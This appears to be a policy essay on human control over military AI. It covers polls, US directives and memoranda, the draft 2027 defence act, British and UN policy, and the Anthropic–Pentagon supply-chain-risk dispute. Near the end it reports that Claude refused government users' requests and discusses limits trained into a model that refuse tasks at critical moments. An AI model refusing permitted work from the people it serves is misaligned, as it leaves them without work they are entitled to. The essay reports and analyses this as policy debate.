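Three American polls from early 2026 asked about lethal decisions and surveillance. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted for a technology think tank, questioned 1,976 adults on 25 February, three days before the war in Iran began. Morning Consult also polled 2,200 adults on 6–8 March for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which published the results as its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone on 19–23 March.

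| Poll | What people were asked | Yes or support | No or oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | Should a human always make the final decision before any use of lethal force? | 79% | not given |
| ARI | Should a human operator have to approve lethal force before an AI system can kill? | 72% | 13% |
| ARI | Should AI weapons "ever be allowed to decide on their own when to take a human life"? | 29% | 57% |
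| Quinnipiac University | "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" | 36% | 51% |
| Quinnipiac University | Do you support or oppose the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes? | 45% | 44% |
| ARI | Should the government be allowed to use AI to continuously track citizens' communications and movements? | 24% | 62% |

People strongly favour a human decision before a killing, but the level of support depends on the question. In ARI's poll, 29 percent would let AI weapons decide alone, while only 13 percent opposed a rule that a person must approve. Some respondents may have had exceptions in mind, such as missile defence, since the first question asked whether weapons should "ever" decide. Others may not have read closely. Answers to the two surveillance questions differ even more, probably because one mentions security and the other American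 citizens. In Morning Consult's poll, 46 percent would allow AI surveillance only of specific targets and with a court's warrant.

Republicans and Democrats agree about final decisions but not about targeting. In Morning Consult's poll, 81 percent of each group wanted a human to make the final decision. In Quinnipiac's, 56 percent of Republicans and 20 percent of Democrats favoured AI selecting targets. The US military says AI can select targets while humans make the final decision, because software proposes and people approve. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators in May that "humans make decisions", according to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026).

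None of these questions asked how carefully the person should check. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender name and the commander who approved the school in Minab as a target would both meet the requirement that 79 percent supported, as it was worded. Most respondents probably imagined something more thorough. Few had much information, since Mother Jones reported that in a September poll only 8 percent of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in Iran.

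*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. The survey described six military uses of AI, from non-lethal decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. In every country, people supported fully autonomous lethal force least. But the best predictor of support across all six uses was whether a person thought AI in general was beneficial. If that relationship is causal, a popular chatbot could increase public acceptance of targeting software more than a good record of identifying targets would, which is a reason not to treat acceptance as a sign of the software's quality.

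Broad questions about AI make opinions harder to interpret. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one military system often does not apply to another, because the term covers everything from logistics software to autonomous weapons. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports a poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Some of them could have been thinking of a rogue superintelligence and others of an unchecked target list.

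Rivals also affect public opinion. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but views changed if respondents thought another country was building them. The officers in Lushenko's study trusted a system about equally whether or not China or Russia also had it. The two results are compatible, because a person can think a weapon is necessary without thinking it is reliable.

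Public support for banning fully autonomous weapons seems fairly firm even after people hear arguments against a ban. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland showed 1,202 adults arguments for and against an international ban. Majorities of 60 to 64 percent found the opposing arguments convincing, including the claim that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties, but 74 percent still favoured a treaty, down from 81 percent in 2024.

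### Saying and doing

Low trust doesn't stop people from using AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 21 percent said they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share who had used AI for research rose from 37 to 51 percent. It is sensible to use a tool you distrust if you check its answers, but Quinnipiac did not ask whether people did.

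People also judge their own alertness poorly. Hood's agency staff misjudged how much they relied on software's suggestions. In the Quinnipiac poll, Generation Z, the youngest adults surveyed, were the most confident that they could spot a fake video (76 percent) and the most likely to have shared one they later learned was AI-generated (38 percent). They may share more videos, or find out about their mistakes more often. Still, a reviewer's confidence is a weak reason to give them less time or fewer sources.

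The contrast is sharpest in Israel, where military personnel who tested a replica targeting system were wary of its recommendations, yet officers described approving Lavender's names in seconds. One commenter on Schneier's blog wondered whether the test participants behaved differently because researchers were watching. Another explanation is that an officer can doubt a list and still approve names from it because a superior wants more targets by morning.

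Similarly, the British officials who wanted corroboration did not have to start a war the next day. Senior American commanders reportedly waived the check on old records like the one for Minab for the sake of "expediency", though many of them would probably have endorsed it if a researcher had asked.

Polls can show whether a policy has public consent. Most Americans in both parties oppose letting software kill without human approval, and that matters in a democracy even if the software is excellent. But when 75 percent told Morning Consult that AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions, the figure measured public opinion rather than AI's reliability, as it would have if 75 percent had said the opposite.

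A Quinnipiac poll question about medical scans comes closest to testing whether people would want human review even if it added nothing. Quinnipiac asked how people would want their scans read if AI were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3 percent chose AI alone, while 81 percent wanted both AI and a human. They may have assumed that two readers must be better than one, which is false if the human often overrules correct AI readings. Nobody asked whether they would still want both if the combination missed more tumours. A poll on targeting could ask whether people would want a human to approve each strike if that meant more civilian deaths. The answer would show whether they value the human decision for itself or as a safeguard against error.

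Agencies can compare what reviewers say with what they do more directly than pollsters can. They could ask reviewers how often they open the original intercept before approving a translation, then look at the system's access records for the same month. If most reviewers say "nearly always" but the records show they opened it one time in five, managers should plan around the lower figure and find out whether the reviewers lacked the time, the clearance or the motivation.

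## What laws, directives and contracts require of humans

In a Morning Consult poll, nearly eight in ten Americans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. No published US rule requires that. The closest calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the rules for earlier decision points call for less. The rules also differ in how long they are likely to last and whom they bind. Only Congress or a court can undo a statute, while a president can replace a memorandum in a day and the Pentagon can rewrite its directives. A contract binds only the organisations that signed it.

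### The 2024 framework and its replacement

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). The White House framework published with it barred national security agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to make the final decision on someone's asylum status. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack only if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. They also had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

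The framework also let an agency issue an intelligence report that rested solely on AI output, as long as it warned readers clearly enough for them to recognise this. The frame that NGA puts around its machine-generated imagery products would probably have met the rule. The weak point was the word "solely", because an analyst who skimmed a chatbot's draft before sending it could argue that the report no longer rested on AI alone. The framework was formally still in force in spring 2026, when the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo went around the US military, so having the rule was not enough to prevent this.

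On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and replaced them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and from more suppliers. It also forbids them to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties and privacy. Its public text includes none of the 2024 rules on casualty estimates, AI-only reports or nuclear decisions, and mentions "human oversight" only once, to criticise foreign competitors for paying too little attention to it.

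The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The criticism has some merit on surveillance, because a ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what the law already forbids. But the memorandum does require agencies to test AI systems and make sure they are controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. In practice, this requires at most a human on the loop.

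More detailed rules may exist or be on the way. NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems, and directed them to match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". Those civilian rules require human oversight of high-impact uses, so something like the 2024 bans could return. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex. Like most presidential memoranda, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so someone an agency wrongly put under surveillance could not sue for a breach of it.

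Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, takes a kinder view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen reads the memorandum as an attempt to demand both speed and safeguards from companies whose technology the government cannot build itself. But Nguyen also thinks that the executive should not decide alone where to draw the line on domestic surveillance, and that Congress should write the memorandum's main elements into law. The 2024 framework lasted less than two years, which is a good argument for legislation.

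### What binds people before a strike

The table lists the main published US rules at each decision point in early December 2026.

| Decision point | Main published rule | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Surveillance law; NSPM-11 | A judge approves wiretaps of people inside the US, but not of each foreigner abroad |
| Identifying | None specific to AI | Nothing, until someone plans an attack |
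| Assessing | ODNI's analytic standards | Make sure the report meets the standards, whoever or whatever drafted it |
| Releasing | ODNI's standard on citing AI-generated material | Cite the AI, but not check its answer |
| Acting | The law of armed conflict; Directive 3000.09 | Do everything feasible to verify the target; exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons |

The collection of intelligence has the strictest rules, at least for people inside the country. To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, an agency generally needs an order from a special court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In Britain, a minister issues an interception warrant and a senior judge approves it. US law protects foreigners abroad much less, and it would not have required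 a judge to approve surveillance of Ahmad Zaidan's phone in Pakistan.

These laws govern who approves surveillance and have little to do with who proposes it. A program can pick the person to surveil, and the judge sees only what the agency puts in the application. If the application describes overnight travel and frequent changes of phone but omits that software chose the person for those habits, the judge may assume an investigator noticed them in a suspect.

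The gap in these requirements is widest when something is first identified. No AI-specific rule requires a second look when an analyst or a program enters the label "missile canisters" in a database. The duty to verify applies once somebody plans an attack, and by then the label may be years old, as the one on the Minab compound was.

The analytic standards apply to a report on the Orsa whether a person or a language model wrote it, so an agency cannot avoid them by having a model write the report. But they describe what a good report contains and don't require a person to have read the intercept. The citation standard of December 2024 is part of ODNI's own sourcing rules, so it probably remained in force after NSM-25 ended.

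### Why Directive 3000.09 leaves out targeting software

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023, is the Pentagon's main rule on machines and lethal force. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over both. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

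The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Some vagueness is defensible, since a missile-defence battery and a drone hunting one person need different amounts of judgment. But it also makes a breach hard to show. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name and one who spent a day on it could both say that their level of judgment was appropriate.

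The directive does not cover Maven, and would not cover tools like Lavender if the US used them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, say that such software has escaped scrutiny because officials presume that it preserves human judgment by shaping the use of force rather than carrying it out. The directive's purpose helps explain this, since it aims to prevent unintended engagements, in which a weapon attacks something nobody chose. If software recommends a building and an officer selects it, the attack is intended, however bad the information was. The missiles at Minab flew to the coordinates people had given them, so by the directive's standard the weapons did not fail.

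There are also practical reasons for the omission. "Decision support" covers Maven but also a spreadsheet that sorts targets by distance, and a senior review designed for a new missile would be slow for software that changes every few weeks. A narrower rule could cover any tool whose output can put a person or place on a target list. That would include Maven and a chatbot whose reading of a ship's manifest goes to a commander, but not the spreadsheet.

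Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems. Under their proposal, the Pentagon would have to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review each AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle, and lawyers would have to review the software as they review weapons. The Pentagon would also have to keep logs and the model's written reasoning.

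Naming one person as responsible takes little effort and would help an inquiry, but it could also make that person a "moral crumple zone", blamed for errors they had no means of checking. Repeated review takes more time. At 15 minutes per target for each of four stages, 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts. A headquarters that has been planning a campaign for weeks has time for that, but one that receives 1,000 new targets in a day does not. The word "carefully" is as vague as "appropriate" unless the directive also specifies what a reviewer must open. A model's written explanation may not match what produced its answer, so logs of which documents it used are probably more useful.

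NSPM-11 ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. No news report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without announcing it.

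It did the latter with its targeting manual. The Joint Chiefs' 2018 edition, which sets out the steps from nomination to damage assessment, is still the newest public version. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026, which Bloomberg obtained, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any.

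A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be true today, since the manual describes a later year. But the promise depends on which decisions count as "critical". If selecting a building counts and labelling it a naval facility does not, the promise would have made no difference at Minab.

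### The draft defence act for 2027

Congress sets much of US military policy through a yearly law, the National Defense Authorization Act. On 10 June 2026, five days after NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 act with new rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association, the rules largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority agreed to include them.

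The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to specify what it involves. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them, intervene and shut them down. They would also have to include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

These rules would have helped more in some cases than in others. A working way to intervene might have saved the American pilot whom a Patriot launcher in automatic mode shot down in 2003. A shutdown control would not have helped with the false report on the Chinese ship, because the software had finished by the time anyone doubted the report. Records of target selection would have helped investigators in both kinds of case. If Maven had kept them for Minab, they might have shown whether the warning about old data reached the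 people who used the system.

Another provision would set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This provision could improve knowledge most, if people could safely report their own mistakes.

The draft would also ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also wanted to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee did not include that. The draft's ban does not cover AI used to warn a president of incoming missiles. Petrov's satellites could not launch anything in 1983, and the danger was that people might have believed their warnings and acted on them. The 2024 framework was better on this point because it covered actions critical to informing the decision as well as executing it.

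The committee gave the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking whether systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. The committee also urged the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so a smaller office would have more to test.

None of this was law in early December. The House passed its own version in July, while the Senate committee's version stalled over total defence spending and the war with Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Staff of the two chambers began merging the bills in September. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step on a shell bill that may carry the defence act along with government funding, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes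 NDAA* (2026). Thune said the text might come out that weekend. Government funding runs out on 11 December.

Legal 500 does not list the AI rules among the major disputes to resolve, which may mean that they are uncontroversial or only that other disputes are bigger. It expects Congress to pass an act eventually. If the final text omits the AI rules, Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, could bring them back.

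### Britain, the United Nations and China

British policy dates from 2022 and promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase, this wording allows for differences between weapons but sets no standard that an inspector could measure. The campaign group Drone Wars UK, quoted in Computer Weekly, calls the Ministry of Defence's claims "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

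Ministers are now reconsidering even that. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, some officials want human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the paper that there must be a human in the loop, but that the armed forces need to be able to take the human out when required. If commanders decide when that is required, his requirement for a human in the loop constrains them very little.

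The Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the British armed forces, would put such a policy into practice. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls it a strong concept whose success depends partly on trust and on how well organisations work together. On 13 November the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on British targeting plans described as "autonomous by default, human by exception".

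That description could cover two very different arrangements. If the software matches radar tracks to pictures by default and passes the result to an officer, the plan resembles Maven. If it fires by default, and an officer steps in only when something looks unusual, the software determines which cases the officer sees. A cargo ship that it has confidently mislabelled would not look unusual. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, raises another concern, that the ministry fails to record civilian harm. Without such records, Britain could not tell whether the new arrangement killed more civilians by mistake than the old one.

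International rules are further off. Talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter about the company that builds Maven, more than 100 states wanted a new law. The convention works by consensus, so Russia was able to block the mandate. The United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty. The parties instead agreed that by 2028 they would "elaborate by consensus" a text that may have no legal force.

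Even a successful treaty on lethal autonomous weapons would have left out most of the software in this field. The UN describes such a weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages a target without intervention by a human operator. In Gaza and Iran, a person approved each strike or list of strikes, so the tools already in use fall outside that definition. Autonomous weapons may well become a serious problem.

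China and the United States have made only non-binding promises to each other about human control. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that statement. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the written statements released after the talks did not include the agreement. China's account referred more generally to keeping AI under human control. The 2026 promise is much broader than the nuclear one and would be harder to verify, since a foreign government can't see whether an officer read a file before approving it. Neither country has said what counts as human involvement.

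### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Where no law or directive limits how an agency uses AI, the supplier's contract may be the only binding limit. Anthropic tried to keep two such limits in its dealings with the Pentagon, barring the use of its language model Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Talks broke down in the winter, and in March 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Agencies normally reserve that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

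On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public views on AI safety. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

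Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small sample. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon's main concern is that a weapon or command system might stop working because a company disapproved of the mission. The appeals court accepted this argument, and the majority thought it reasonable to fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The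 court noted that Claude had refused government users' requests, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment, and that Anthropic later fixed the refusals. But a commander cannot plan around a refusal that the supplier will fix next month.

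The two sides also describe the limits differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Such terms would be far broader than the two limits Anthropic names and would rule out much of what Maven does. Yet the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in Iran even after the talks collapsed. Neither side has publicly quoted enough of the contract to show who is right.

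### Whether a supplier should set limits

Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for each of its limits, and each reason deserves a different answer. The limit on autonomous weapons is based on reliability, so it works like the weight limit on the bridge in Simpson and Müller's example. The company that trained a model may know better than the buyer where it fails, and a buyer who exceeds the limit takes on the blame. A limit like this ought to come with test results and lapse when a later model passes the tests. The Pentagon could also respond by running its own tests, if the government built the independent testing capacity that practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey found lacking.

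The surveillance limit rests on a view about rights, and here the Pentagon has the better argument about authority. Voters can remove the people who write surveillance law, but not the managers of a software company. A different company could use the same power to forbid operations that most people support. However, companies don't have to sell to the Pentagon. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its staff protested, and Palantir took over the work. If a company refuses at the time of sale, the government is free to find another supplier and doesn't face an unexpected refusal in the middle of an operation.

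The Pentagon could also have refused to buy Claude. The risk label goes further, because it reaches contractors who want to use Claude in their own defence work. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, wrote that Congress passed the law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. In June, before either court ruled, NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its aims, one of which is that no company should be able to disable or degrade a system the armed forces depend on. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

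Much of the court's worry was about limits that the company trains into the model rather than writes into a contract. A written term leaves the decision with people, who can argue about it beforehand. A model may refuse at a bad moment, or refuse a lawful task because it has misread the request. But a supplier cannot see how an agency uses its software on a classified network, so it may have no way to enforce a limit without training it into the model. As a compromise, the supplier could list in advance what the model will refuse, and the buyer could test those refusals before anybody relies on the system.

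One supplier's limits may have little effect, because the Pentagon turned to other vendors and NSPM-11 directs agencies to keep several available. Unless every leading company insisted on the same terms, the limits would mostly affect which company's model agencies use.

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have required a person to check anything at the first four decision points. A person approved each of Lavender's names, so on the usual definition no autonomous weapon was involved, and no one in Gaza or Minab was an American under domestic surveillance. A supplier that wanted better human review could instead ask for a term requiring a named person to open the original evidence before the model's output goes onto a target list or into a report that could lead to force. The system would have to log that they did. The Pentagon might accept this more easily than a ban, since commanders would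 still choose the missions.
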